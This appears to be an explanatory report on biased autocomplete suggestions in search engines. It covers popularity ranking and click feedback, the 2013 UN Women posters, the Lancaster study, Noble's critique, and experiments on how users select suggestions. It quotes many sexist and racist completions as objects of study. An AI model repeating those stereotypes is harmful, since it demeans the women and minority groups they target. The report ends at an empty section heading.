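# Sexist and racist autocomplete suggestions in search engines, and how user behaviour entrenches them

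## How search engines produce and rank autocomplete suggestions

Search engines' autocomplete feature suggests complete queries to someone who has typed part of one. When a user types "women should", for example, a list of longer queries appears under the search box, and selecting one submits it. The engine draws these lists largely from what earlier users searched for. Most suggestions are ordinary and useful, but some have contained sexist or racist statements about whole groups of people. Selecting such a statement adds another search for it to the records from which the engine builds later lists, so a prejudice common in past searches can remain in the suggestions partly because the engine keeps offering it.

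A prefix is the part of a query that the user has typed so far. A suggestion, or completion, is a full query that the engine offers for that prefix. The query log is the engine's record of the queries people submit and the suggestions they select.

*A Survey of Query Auto Completion in Information Retrieval* (Cai and de Rijke, 2016) traces autocomplete to a 1968 method for saving programmers keystrokes and to typing aids for people with physical disabilities. Google brought it to the general public in 2004 with Google Suggest. Google now calls each suggestion a "prediction" because, as it explained in 2018, the feature is meant to complete a search that someone already intended, not to propose new kinds of search. But someone who has typed two words may not have decided on the rest.

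### From keystroke to list

A search engine does most of the work of autocomplete before the user starts typing. It counts how often each full query occurs in its log and stores the queries in a trie, a branching structure in which queries that begin with the same letters share a path, with each query's count at the end of its path. In Cai and de Rijke's example, "seafox" and "seafood" share a path up to "seafo" and split at the next letter. Because the engine can sort the completions of a prefix in advance, it can fetch the top few almost instantly, even for a single letter with a vast number of completions.

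After each keystroke, the engine follows the prefix down the trie and collects candidate suggestions. A second ranking step then reorders them using information available only at that moment, such as the time, the place and the user's recent searches. At some point before display, the engine also removes any that its filters or policies bar. It then cuts the remaining list to a fixed length and shows it. In 2018, Google showed up to ten suggestions on a desktop computer and about five on a phone. In Google's own example, typing "san f" brings up San Francisco weather, and adding an "e" replaces the San Francisco suggestions with ones about San Fernando.

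This outline comes from published research. Commercial search engines keep their exact rules private, so we can only infer that a given engine works this way in detail, though company statements support the main steps.

### Popularity ranking

The simplest way to order the candidates is by how often people have searched for them. Cai and de Rijke credit Ziv Bar-Yossef and Naama Kraus, who described the method in 2011 as "most popular completion". For a prefix p and a full query q that begins with p,

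score(q, p) = f(q) / F(p)

where f(q) is the number of times q appears in the log and F(p) is the number of times any query beginning with p appears. The score is a share: of all the past searches that began this way, how many ended as q?

Take an invented log that holds 1,000 searches beginning "women should", spread over five different queries.

| Position | Full query | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
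| 1 | women should stay at home | 400 | 0.40 |
| 2 | women should lift weights | 250 | 0.25 |
| 3 | women should take creatine | 200 | 0.20 |
| 4 | women should be priests | 100 | 0.10 |
| 5 | women should get mammograms | 50 | 0.05 |

An engine with room for three lines shows the first three. Everyone who types "women should" now sees "women should stay at home" at the top, although 60% of the earlier searchers wanted something else. If the user goes on to type a "t", only the creatine query still matches, and its score becomes 1. (Cai and de Rijke divide by the size of the whole log instead of F(p). With ten million searches in the log the top query would score 0.00004, but the order for any one prefix comes out the same.)

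The number of searches doesn't show why people made them. The 400 searches might come from people who believe that women should stay at home, from students writing against the idea, or from people looking for the source of a quotation. Google has defended itself on these grounds, saying that a shocking prediction may come from users who wanted specific, harmless content. This is plausible for many queries, but whatever the reasons for the searches, people reading the list see only the suggested sentence.

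Most logs also do not record whether the user typed the query in full or selected it from the list of suggestions. According to Cai and de Rijke, a traditional log typically holds the final query, an anonymous user number and a time. Only "high-resolution" logs, such as one that researchers collected at Yahoo, record each keystroke and the suggestions displayed. If 50 users select the top suggestion in the invented example, its count rises to 450 out of 1,050 and its score to 0.43, although none of them typed it in full. Google does not state in its public explanations whether it discounts such selections.

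### Time, place and the individual user

Ranking suggestions by popularity works well only if people keep searching as they did in the past, and often they don't. Searches for "MH17" rose sharply in July 2014, when flight MH17 crashed, and a ranking built on years of accumulated counts would have placed the query far too low. Other queries are seasonal. *Deep Learning Methods for Query Auto Completion* (Gupta, Joshi and Agrawal, 2023), a tutorial by Microsoft researchers, gives the example of the prefix "ha", for which "halloween" is the better guess in October and "harry potter" at other times.

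One remedy is to count only the last few days, or only the last few thousand searches that began with the prefix. Another is to forecast. In the simplest version the engine estimates tomorrow's count as

λ × (today's count) + (1 − λ) × (the previous smoothed estimate)

with λ between 0 and 1. If a query has run at 100 searches a day and jumps to 1,000, then λ = 0.5 gives a forecast of 550. Cai and de Rijke report that rankings from long-run totals alone do worse than rankings from recent data alone, and that a combination of the two does best. So developers have a good reason to make the lists respond quickly. The same arithmetic lets a rumour or a joke about some group climb a list within days, particularly under a rare prefix where few other queries compete with it.

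Suggestions also depend on the user's language and location. Someone in San Diego who types "uni" probably wants the university there, and the Microsoft tutorial counts ranking the Los Angeles campus first as an error. In a 2020 account of the feature, Google showed "driving test" completed with local place names in California and Ontario, and with the Canadian spelling "centre" in Ontario.

The user's earlier searches can shift the order too. Bar-Yossef and Kraus turned each candidate, and the queries the user had just made, into vectors (lists of numbers that stand for their content) and measured how closely they pointed the same way. Their final score mixes this similarity with popularity:

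α × similarity + (1 − α) × popularity

with both parts put on a common scale and α again between 0 and 1. Someone who has just searched for "richard nixon" and types "am" might then get "american presidents". Where the earlier searches have no bearing on the new one, popularity has to do the work.

Some experimental systems have also used the searcher's age and gender. Gupta and colleagues give the example of people who type "i". Women under 25 tend to want Instagram, while men between 25 and 44 tend to want the film database IMDb. In the study they describe, the user's location and long-term search history helped most, and personal information of all kinds improved the ranking by up to 9% over popularity alone. Google does not list gender among the factors for its own predictions.

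With this many signals, developers train a model to set the weights instead of setting them by hand. Each training example pairs a prefix with a candidate query, labelled 1 if the user eventually submitted that query and 0 otherwise. The model learns to weight features such as recent popularity, length and similarity to earlier searches so that queries labelled 1 rank highest. The labels don't record whether a query was true, kind or worth suggesting to someone else. Some models also learn from suggestions that users ignore. If "facebook" stays at the top while someone slowly types "facetime", an adaptive ranker can treat the slow typing as evidence against "facebook" and move it down.

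Clicks are imperfect evidence of which suggestions users prefer. In the Yahoo log, clicks clustered on the top suggestions, which Cai and de Rijke describe as position bias, the tendency to select items higher in a list whatever their merit. A model that treats every click as a sign of preference will be skewed by clicks that were due to position.

### What Google and Microsoft disclose, and the part of language models

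Google says its autocomplete systems start with common and trending queries that match what the user has typed, then adjust for other factors. Its current help page lists these as the query's language, the location it comes from, trending interest and the user's past searches. Google does not publish how much weight each factor gets. It also says that autocomplete is more than a list of the most common searches, and that people should not compare it with Google Trends, the company's public tool for measuring search interest.

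Search engines can suggest queries that nobody has submitted before. In 2016 Cai and de Rijke wrote that, as far as they knew, commercial engines offered only completions that real people had searched for. But their survey also cites a figure of 15% for the share of daily queries that one engine had never seen, and for a long, unusual prefix the log may hold no match. In 2020 Google addressed this by predicting part of the query. Few people search for "the name of the thing at the front of a ship", but many search for "the front of a ship", so the engine can supply the ending. Google's help page now also says that single words and phrases come from both real searches and "word patterns found across the web".

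In 2020, Microsoft's *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing* announced that its search engine, Bing, would use a language model to write suggestions for long queries as the user typed. A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Until then, Bing could only finish the current word of such a query. The new feature could add a whole phrase after "best way to repair burnt", and Microsoft stressed that it did not depend on previously seen data. The most frequent prefixes still usually got suggestions from past queries. These probably include short prefixes that name a group, such as "women should", although Microsoft did not specify a cutoff.

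Gupta and colleagues list offensive, ungrammatical and invented suggestions among the faults of generated autocomplete. *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion* (2026) likewise warns that language models can produce unsafe completions, or queries for things that do not exist, unless developers control them carefully. A company can search a stock of past queries for offensive entries ahead of time, but if a model composes suggestions after the keystroke, the company has to check them just before display.

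In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced what it called the biggest upgrade to the search box in over 25 years, with "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete" to help users formulate a question. Axios's *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* (2026) also reported that the box expands for longer queries and offers suggestions along the way. Google's announcement names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the default model for AI Mode, its conversational search, but does not state whether that model also produces the suggestions in the box or what data they come from. Google's help page still describes autocomplete predictions as a reflection of real searches. The older system is therefore probably still running, with generated suggestions beside it or on top of it, but Google has not explained how the two work together.

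### How developers score the lists

A developer who changes the ranking needs a number that shows whether the lists got better. The standard one is mean reciprocal rank. For each test case, find the query that the user finally submitted and note its position in the list. The score is one divided by that position: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and 0 if the query is missing. Averaged over N cases,

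MRR = (1/N) × Σ (1 / position of the submitted query)

*AmazonQAC* (2024), which presents a large set of shopping searches, applies this measure to the top ten suggestions and adds a cruder one, success at 10, which is the fraction of cases in which the final query appears among those ten. *Search Intenion Network for Personalized Query Auto-Completion in E-Commerce* (2024) uses the first suggestion the user clicked, instead of the final query, as the correct answer. It still includes popularity ranking among the methods a new system has to beat.

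*Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) tested two sources of suggestions on 20 million searches that some 650,000 people made on the AOL search engine in 2006. For queries of two words or more, completions drawn from the search log reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.366. A system would get that score if it put the right query first a little more than a third of the time and missed it otherwise. Completions drawn from anchor text, the clickable words of links on web pages, reached 0.443. The log did better on shorter queries. Past searches are a good source of suggestions, but not the only workable one.

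Suppose the next 1,000 people who type "women should" want the five queries in the same proportions as in the invented log, and the engine shows three lines. On this measure, popularity ranking scores 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.20 × 1/3, or about 0.59, and no other list of three would score higher. If a developer suppresses "women should stay at home" and moves the rest up a place, the score falls to 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.03, or about 0.38. Over a whole log the loss would be tiny, since few searches begin this way. Still, suppressing any query that people go on to submit lowers the score, however demeaning the query is. When the test data come from a live engine, the test also counts the top line as correct if a user with no firm intention simply took it.

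The other common measure of autocomplete is how much typing it saves. Someone who types the 12 characters of "women should" and then selects the 25-character query "women should lift weights" has saved 13 of 25 keystrokes, or 52%. Cai and de Rijke cite a saving of more than 50% for Yahoo users who selected suggestions for English queries in 2014. Google said in 2018 that autocomplete reduces typing by about 25% on average, which it estimated saves over 200 years of typing time a day. Yahoo's figure is probably higher because it covers only people who used the suggestions. Both savings are large, which helps explain why search engines have filtered autocomplete rather than removing it.

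### What counts as a biased suggestion

Neither measure captures harm, so studying harm requires a separate definition. *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?* (Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai, 2020) defines a suggestion as problematic if people perceive it as biased, offensive or otherwise harmful. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) adopts this broad definition and specifies that it also covers misinformation, violent content and adult content. This report deals with the biased suggestions within that range, those that demean or stereotype a social group.

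The definition rests on perception, and people differ in what they find harmful, so any count of problematic suggestions depends partly on who judges them. Perception also depends on context. In a series of experiments with online participants, Olteanu and colleagues varied the typed fragment, the searcher's supposed intent and the list of suggestions. They distinguish suggestions that are problematic on their own from those that are problematic only for a particular prefix. As a hypothetical example, a history student might look up a list of terrorist attacks, but offering that query to someone who has typed only "muslims" insinuates a link between Muslims and terrorism.

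The most obvious biased suggestions contain a slur, a word whose use is itself an insult to a group. A suggestion can also make a demeaning claim using only words that are harmless on their own. Hazen and colleagues give the example "girls are [not that smart]", where the brackets mark the part that the engine would add.

A stereotype may not sound hostile. Hazen and colleagues give the examples "men do not [cry]", "girls are [bad at math]" and "immigrants [steal jobs]", each of which ascribes a trait or habit to a whole group in everyday words. Stereotypes can be hard to separate from demeaning claims. Hazen and colleagues classify the suggestion that girls are not smart as harmful speech and the one that they are bad at math as a stereotype, but a reader could reasonably put both in either category.

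The last kind is invisible in any single suggestion. Imagine that an engine completes the names of male politicians mostly with their policies and the names of female politicians mostly with their husbands and clothes. A reviewer checking the suggestions one at a time would approve them all, because none is offensive on its own. As Hazen and colleagues note, the bias appears only when someone collects many lists and compares the groups. Such comparisons need care, because Google warns that similar topics will not always get similar predictions. For example, "trip to New York" may bring up Christmas while "trip to San Francisco" brings up Yosemite. An outside observer also can't tell whether a gap between the lists for men and women comes from what people search for, from the ranking, or from a filter that removes more suggestions for one group than for the other.

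## The UN Women posters and the Lancaster University study of 2013

Biased suggestions became widely known in 2013 through an advertising campaign and a linguistics paper. The campaign put a few of Google's suggestions about women on posters. The paper sorted thousands of suggestions about twelve social groups. Together they started an argument about whether the suggestions reflect what society thinks and how much the search engine is to blame.

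### The posters

The agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai made the posters for UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality. Each shows a woman's face with a Google search box over her mouth, and the box contains a prefix and four suggestions. Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about racism in search engines, lists them:

| Prefix | Suggestions on the poster (in no particular order) |
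|---|---|
| women should | be slaves; stay at home; not speak in church; be in the kitchen |
| women cannot | be trusted; drive; speak in church; be bishops |
| women need to | know their place; be disciplined; be put in their places; be controlled |
| women should not | vote; have rights; box; work |

UN Women (2013) said in its announcement that the searches were genuine and were made on 9 March 2013. It did not say where, and press reports disagree. Business Insider reported that the agency searched from Dubai. The Next Web's *These UN ads use Google autocomplete to show many people think women* (2013), citing the trade magazine Adweek, put the searches in the United States.

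People who repeated the searches got mixed results. In New York, the top suggestion for "women should" was "women's shoulder bags", according to Business Insider, which attributed the difference to location. A writer for Adweek (2013) also got shoulder bags, followed by "women should be in combat", but other prefixes from the campaign produced much the same suggestions as on the posters. A missing space after "should" may explain the bags better than location does, since "women should" is also the start of "women shoulder bags". The blog post *Google completions and sexism* (2013) reports getting shoulder tattoos when the final space was left off.

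Suggestions differed between versions of Google, however. Taube (2013), in *Sexist search engines?*, reported that the German version offered no suggestions for "women should". In October 2013, contributors to the citizen-media site Global Voices tried similar phrases in their own languages. The title of the site's article, *‘Women Should Be Submissive’, and Other Google Autocomplete Suggestions* (2013), comes from one of the suggestions they found.

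UN Women said the lists revealed "the widespread prevalence of sexism and discrimination against women". Christopher Hunt, the campaign's art director, told Adweek that the ads highlighted "popular opinions across the world wide web". The ad agency wrote in its awards entry on Love the Work that "we held up a mirror to the world". UN Women did not direct the campaign at Google. Taube reported that UN Women hoped to reach the many users whose searches produce the suggestions, and had no plans to sue the search companies.

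The agency claimed 1.2 billion impressions, and according to UN Women's *The Autocomplete Truth* (2018), the campaign became Adweek's most shared ad of 2013. The posters are weak evidence, though, because each shows only four suggestions. Google typically showed ten at the time, as Matt McGee pointed out in Search Engine Land's *Are Google Searches The Best Way To Highlight Discrimination Against Women?*, and viewers can't tell what the others were.

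### Baker and Potts's 2,690 questions

Paul Baker and Amanda Potts of Lancaster University studied autocomplete more systematically in *Why do white people have thin lips?* (2013). They combined question words with terms for social groups to make prefixes such as "why do black", "do gay people" and "should jews". They entered these into Google, collected 2,690 suggested questions about 12 groups, and sorted the questions by the quality each one referred to.

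Google suggested questions about the appearance or behaviour of Muslims and Jewish people, and about the sexual attitudes of white people. In a short summary, *In the press* (2013), Baker named male, black and gay people as the groups with the most negative stereotypes. Women are not on that list, although the posters showed sexist suggestions about them. But the posters used prefixes such as "women should", which calls for a rule that women ought to follow, while the study used questions such as "why do men", which is a natural start to a complaint.

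Baker and Potts also tried the word "people" as a control, since it names no particular group. According to HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*, "people" drew the highest proportion of negative questions, mostly about why people do hurtful things. Much of the negativity probably comes from the form of the question, because someone who is content with how others behave has little reason to ask why they do it. A count of negative questions is therefore a poor measure of prejudice, since it treats a question about why people in general are cruel the same as one that attributes cruelty to black people as a group.

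The method has other limits. Baker and Potts counted suggestions, not searches, so a question asked by a few hundred people counted the same as one asked by millions. Google had also already filtered the lists they saw. In 2013 the company had removal policies for pornography, violence and hate speech, and if these protected one group more than another, that group would look less stereotyped in the suggestions than in the actual searches. Sorting the questions also takes judgement, since one reader might file the question about thin lips under insults and another under curiosity about anatomy.

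Baker and Potts also did not test how readers react. The Mail Online nevertheless ran the story under a title asking whether Google was making us racist. In *Beyond 'auto-complete search forms'* (2013), Potts objected that this reversed their argument that users may have made Google racist. Baker, however, thought that young or uncritical readers might absorb the stereotypes, and that people who already held them might feel confirmed in their views. Both wanted users to be able to flag offensive suggestions, which Google now allows.

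### The argument that autocomplete is a mirror

Google's own defence was close to Potts's point about users. The company described its predictions as "a reflection of the search activity of all Web users" and of the content of web pages, according to Mazzoni (2013), in *Ad Campaign Addresses Persistent Sexism in Google Searches*. It added that algorithms chose the predictions without human intervention. A reviewer for the advertising magazine Directory went further, concluding in *The Autocomplete Truth* (2013) that searches reveal "what we think as a society". This argument clears the search engine of blame only if suggestions reflect real searches, searches reflect beliefs, and showing the suggestions adds nothing to existing prejudice.

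Suggestions mostly reflect real searches, but search engines favour some, such as trending ones, and filter out others. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021), a study of stereotypes in language models, used about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 social groups, taken from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo suggestions. Most of the offensive ones came from Yahoo. Google offered no completions for some frequently targeted groups, and none of the three engines produced stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. In 2013, Baker and Potts had found gay people among the groups with the most negative questions. The difference probably arose because the companies stopped showing such questions, not because users stopped asking them.

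Determined users can also create a suggestion on purpose. *Responsible epistemic technologies*, by the philosophers Miller and Record, describes a 2013 defamation case against Google in Israel. The plaintiff's lawyers got the search engine to suggest "takes chocolate milk" after the judge's name, and claimed that they could easily have made it "takes bribe".

The step from searches to beliefs is much weaker, partly because the prefix has already selected who is asking. *Google completions and sexism* asks what "women should" would bring up in a world that had mostly overcome sexism, and answers that sentences with that beginning "are just not going to end well". People who regard women as equals rarely have a reason to start a search that way. The cover of Noble's book shows a similar case, with nine suggestions for "why are black women so", among them "angry", "loud", "lazy" and "confident".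 Anyone who typed that prefix was already assuming that black women have some trait in excess, or was looking up other people who assume it, so people with no such idea are not counted.

Some people who search for such a sentence only want its source. The same blogger had just searched for "Women should not speak in church", one of the sentences on the posters, to find out which of the biblical letters attributed to Paul it came from (I Corinthians). McGee suggested that a student might type "women cannot be bishops" to learn which religions exclude women from that role.

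The campaign then produced many such searches. The text accompanying the video version, UN Women's *The Autocomplete Truth* (2013), urged viewers to try the search themselves. Mazzoni found from Google Trends that US interest in "women shouldn't" and "women need to" peaked after the launch, and Taube reported that "women should" was for a time among the most common searches in the country. Most of these people were presumably checking whether the posters were true. If they submitted one of the suggested sentences, a simple popularity ranking would have counted searches by people appalled by it the same as searches by people who believed it.

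A list of suggestions also doesn't show how many people made the searches behind it. In the invented log from the previous section, "women should stay at home" had 400 of the 1,000 searches under its prefix, for a score of 0.40. If attitudes improved so much that only 100 people started a search this way, but in the same proportions, the query's count would fall to 40. Its score would still be 0.40, so the list would not change. A real search engine presumably requires a minimum number of searches, but nobody outside the company knows what it is. The same ten suggestions could therefore come from a few thousand people or from several million.

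Inquirer POP describes a viral claim that people made 163 million searches between March and August 2020 for how to hit a woman without anyone seeing. News sites took the number from a paper in a psychology journal, but the fact-checking site Snopes compared it with Google's search data and found it false.

Miller and Record dispute the remaining premise, that showing a suggestion adds nothing, with the example of a father who worries about his daughter's weight and types "is my daughter". Completing the query with "overweight" may save him time. But the search engine makes the same suggestion to nearly everyone who types those words, including parents who had never had the thought. They can't avoid reading it, and Miller and Record cite psychological research in which people later remember a claim but forget that it came from a source they distrusted. Parents who select the suggestion also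 help to keep it on the list.

Google accepts part of this reasoning. It says that predictions are not assertions of fact or opinion, but concedes that people may take them that way. In 2020 Google explained that it restricts predictions about named individuals so that people do not form an impression of someone from predictions alone. A reader could form an impression of Muslims or of women in the same way. Neither the posters nor the Lancaster study can establish how strongly suggestions influence people, which would require experiments.

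### Noble's criticism and the best reply to it

Safiya Noble valued the posters as a critique of sexism but objected that the campaign "fails to implicate the algorithms or search engines". In her view, it reinforced the idea that users are the problem. She argues that when people see racist or sexist output as "a simple mirror of the collective", they come to regard it as normal and unavoidable, and no one asks the company to change anything. She also asks how a minority could ever influence the way a search engine represents it if the majority rules. Ranking by popularity creates this problem because other people's searches about black women can easily outnumber black women's searches about themselves.

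Noble's explanation centres on commercial incentives. She argues that because Google sells advertising, it ranks information in ways that suit its advertisers and its own profits, even where the results demean people with little power to object. She quotes Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who warned as graduate students that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and away from consumers. Her best-known example is the search "black girls", which in 2011 returned a first page full of pornography although she had typed no sexual word. In an interview with the Illinois News Bureau, she pointed out that website owners use money and technical skill to push their pages up the results.

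This account explains results pages better than it explains suggestions. A pornography site earns money from a high position, but it is hard to see who would pay for "women should be slaves" to appear under a search box, and the query log alone can produce that suggestion. The commercial argument still applies to suggestions in a weaker form. Google profits when people search more easily, so it has a reason to keep autocomplete running for as many prefixes as possible and to tolerate some offensive lists. The company has not said this; it is an inference from its business. Taube reported that another search engine, Germany's MetaGer, switched its suggestions off after its staff saw the offensive ones that the system generated.

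Users seem to hold a similar view of who is responsible. Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular search engine users for *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*. They did not treat suggestions as neutral and largely held the companies responsible for inappropriate ones, though they recognised that moderation at such a scale is difficult. The sample is too small to show how common this view is.

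A better version of the mirror argument concerns evidence instead of blame. People tend to give polite answers when a survey asks about stereotypes, as *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* points out, but they often question a search engine alone at home. Miller and Record criticise the mirror argument but grant that autocomplete can inform people about views that mainstream channels underreport. Without it, they write, someone might not know that others wondered whether Barack Obama was a Muslim. If a company removes every ugly suggestion, it also removes a sign that many people are asking such questions.

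Comparing the suggestions for men and women can also answer part of the objection about prefixes. When Mazzoni tried "men need to", Google suggested "feel needed" and "ejaculate", and its suggestions for what men shouldn't do were about shorts and flip-flops. McGee's list for "men cannot" included "be trusted", as did the one for women, but nothing about voting or having rights. The wording of the prefixes can't easily explain that difference, since only the sex changed, though different people may be asking about each sex.

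Actual search rates make the comparison stronger still. Miller and Record cite a finding that American parents are 2.5 times more likely to search for "Is my son gifted?" than for "Is my daughter gifted?", and twice as likely to ask whether a daughter is overweight as whether a son is. Yet girls are 11% more likely than boys to be in a gifted programme, and boys are 9% more likely to be overweight. Figures like these are good evidence of how parents see their children, but researchers can collect them from search data without a search engine suggesting "overweight" to everyone who types "is my daughter".

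## Experiments on how people respond to suggestions

User behaviour can entrench a biased suggestion only if people who see it select it. The most detailed public measurements of how people use the suggestion list date from 2014, when teams at Microsoft and Yahoo examined what users clicked and where they looked. There is less evidence on whether suggestions also change what people believe, and most of it concerns elections.

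### When and where people select

In *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014) sampled about 1.6 million queries that people submitted to Bing in the first week of February 2014. People selected the second suggestion in the list less than 40% as often as the first, and lower ones even less often. Because Microsoft's data are proprietary, the paper gives only ratios, not how often Bing's users selected any suggestion at all.

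People were most likely to select a suggestion after typing slightly more than half of their query. They made about 38% of selections right after typing the last letter of a word and almost 15% after typing the space that followed, so just over half came at a break between words. "Women should" ends at such a break and makes up about half of a query like "women should lift weights".

Some selections had little to do with the suggestion's content. People selected suggestions more often when the next letter was far from the previous one on the keyboard, and around rare letter sequences, which are probably hard to spell. Many people typed the entire query and then picked it from the list instead of pressing the return key. Selecting a fully typed query can't contribute to a feedback loop, since the same query would have entered the log anyway.

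The Yahoo log recorded every keystroke, so it also shows what people did before they clicked. In *A Two-Dimensional Click Model for Query Auto-Completion*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2014) studied 125,392 sessions on computers and 31,227 on iPhones. The top two suggestions took 75.4% of clicks on computers and 77.5% on phones. Yet in 60.7% of the computer sessions, the query the user finally clicked had already appeared among the top three suggestions for a shorter prefix, and the user had kept typing. One user passed over "obamacare healthcare bill" three times before selecting it.

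A likely reason is that people typing fast don't look at every list, so ignoring a suggestion is poor evidence that someone rejected it. When Li and colleagues trained a ranking model on all the lists shown to users, it achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.436, slightly worse than the 0.447 achieved by simple popularity ranking. Training on only the last list before the click raised the score to 0.514.

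### Better, or only higher?

People might choose lower suggestions less often because the engine puts the best ones first, or because they favour the top of any list. Mitra and colleagues could not separate the two explanations with their logs. In *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*, Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues (2014) separated them by changing the order of the suggestions.

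Researchers gave 25 people 14 search tasks, such as finding the population of Japan or the altitude of Machu Picchu, while a device recorded where they looked. For about half the tasks the search engine showed its suggestions in the usual order, and for the rest it shuffled them at random. The participants knew the device was tracking their eyes, but not that the researchers were interested in autocomplete. None of them noticed the shuffling.

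People looked at the first suggestion for an average of 555 milliseconds in the usual order and 524 milliseconds in the shuffled order. They looked at the last suggestion in the usual order for 24 milliseconds. If they had been trying to find the best query, they should have looked much further down the shuffled lists, but they looked barely any further. They selected the top suggestion in 16.3% of searches with the usual order and 16.9% with the shuffled order.

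The result about looking is more secure than the one about selecting. The study covered only 331 searches, and each of those two percentages represents about 27 selections, so it could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points. The quality of the suggestions may also have affected whether people used them. The estimated probability that someone used any suggestion fell from 29% to 19% when the order was random, though a drop of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.075). The shuffled lists contained only suggestions that the engine had ranked highly enough to show. Nobody tested whether people would select an insulting or absurd suggestion because it was at the top.

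Participants who opened any result pages opened about 17% more of them when the suggestions were shuffled. This hints that they had accepted queries that were close to what they wanted but less useful.

The 12 touch-typists tended to watch the suggestions as they typed, whereas four participants who looked at the keyboard largely ignored them. So typing skill probably affects whose preferences are recorded in the log through clicks.

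### Why a click is weak evidence

Position bias, this pull towards the top of a list, distorts the click counts in a log. Models of clicking usually assume that people can select only what they have looked at. For a suggestion at position k,

P(click) = P(looks at position k) × P(selects it, having looked)

Suppose, as an invented example, that two suggestions are equally attractive, so that 20% of the people who look at either one click it. If 90% of users look at the first position and 30% look at the fourth, 18% of users will click the suggestion in first place and 6% will click the one in fourth. The first suggestion then looks three times as popular in the log. An engine that ranks by clicks will keep it on top, and the next day's clicks will seem to confirm the choice. Engineers can correct for this in training if they can estimate how often people look at each position.

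Even without position bias, a click would show only that the suggestion was good enough at that moment. The user may have wanted exactly that query, needed help spelling it, accepted a similar one because selecting it was quicker than typing, or been curious. Chuang (2013), in *How Keywords Suggestion Influences Users’ Searching Behavior*, observed 13 people in Taiwan searching for celebrities and entertainment. They used Google's suggestions when these matched what they had in mind, but also when a suggestion was unusual or when they didn't know what to type. In the last two situations, the list can produce a search that would not otherwise have happened. The study is too small and narrow to show how common this is, but searches for "are Jews evil" fell after Google removed that suggestion in 2016, which also suggests that the list can prompt searches.

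### Negative suggestions and the "search suggestion effect"

If people select unusual suggestions, they may also be drawn to negative ones. The psychologist Robert Epstein began testing this in 2016, after a popular video accused Google of hiding negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton. For "hillary clinton is", Yahoo's suggestions included "a liar" and Bing's included "a filthy liar", while Google offered only "winning" and "awesome". Google denied favouring any candidate and said it did not show disparaging predictions alongside a person's name.

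*America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, included a preprint on what Epstein and four colleagues call the search suggestion effect. The paper, later published in *Computers in Human Behavior, Volume 160* (2024), describes five experiments with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

In the first experiment, 609 people saw lists of four search suggestions for the 2016 vice-presidential candidates, Tim Kaine and Mike Pence, and either clicked one or typed their own search. When a list included the candidate's name with the word "scandal", people chose that suggestion 41.6% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if all five options were equally attractive. They chose "office" far less often when it replaced "scandal" in otherwise identical lists. But "office" is a dull word, so the gap may reflect how interesting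 the suggestions were as well as how negative they were.

The second experiment, with 1,126 people, varied the position of "scandal" in the list. Participants chose it 45.0% of the time overall, most often when it was at the top and less often with each step down. They were keener to read about scandals involving the other side's candidate, but many also clicked on a scandal about their own. Liberals chose "scandal" 48.7% of the time for Pence, the conservative, and 30.0% for Kaine, the liberal. Conservatives chose it 51.0% of the time for Kaine and 24.0% for Pence.

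Two further experiments used single words and took account of how common and how emotionally arousing each word was. In the first, with 542 people, "suicide" had a 45% chance of being clicked, compared with 10% for a neutral or positive word. In the second, with 302 people, the negative word was "execution" or "racism", and it had a 37% chance of being clicked, compared with 14% for a neutral or positive word. The negative word's share of responses fell as the list grew, from 51% with two suggestions to 39% with four and 23% with eight.

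In all four experiments, people had to respond to a list of suggestions although they had no reason of their own to search. With nothing particular to find, people may well choose whatever looks most striking. Someone who wants Pence's office address would presumably skip a suggestion about a scandal. According to a figure cited in the preprint, people click a suggestion in about 23% of real searches, and the experiments can't show how strongly negative words attract those clicks.

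### From clicks to votes

The fifth experiment measured changes in opinion. Epstein's team recruited 340 Americans who knew little about Australian politics and gave them short biographies of Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, rivals in the 2010 election. After saying how they would vote, most participants saw four suggestions about one candidate and had to click one of them. A positive suggestion led to search results with pages favouring that candidate at the top, and a negative one led to the same results in reverse order. One group saw no suggestions and went straight to results slanted towards one candidate. Everyone then had up to 15 minutes to read before saying again how they would vote.

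The preprint reports the percentage change in the number of people who would vote for the candidate. If 50 people out of 100 support someone beforehand and 67 do afterwards, the change is 34%, although the net shift is only 17 people. The last column below shows how each result would change an even split.

| Suggestions shown | Participants | Change in votes for the candidate | An even split would become |
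|---|---|---|---|
| None (results favour the candidate) | 83 | +39.6% | 70 to 30 |
| Four positive | 91 | +48.9% | 74 to 26 |
| Four negative | 82 | −40.5% | 30 to 70 |
| Three positive, one negative | 84 | −7.5% (not significant) | 46 to 54 |

In the last group, the single negative suggestion took 45.2% of the clicks and roughly cancelled the effect of the three positive ones.

The paper's best-known claim is that suppressing negative suggestions for one candidate can turn a 50/50 split among undecided voters into more than 90/10, but no group in the experiment came near that split. The preprint gets this figure by adding 39.6 and 48.9, the shifts in two separate groups, one of which saw no suggestions. The Daily Caller News Foundation and others repeated the claim.

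A more basic limitation is that the experiment can't show whether a suggestion changes anyone's mind by itself, because every group that read suggestions went on to read slanted results. The group without suggestions shifted almost as much as the group with four positive ones, and both read the same results. The slanted results therefore caused most of the shift, and the suggestions mattered because they determined which results people saw.

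The effect of slanted results has better support. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries and again found a shift of 39.0%.

### The dispute over Epstein's research

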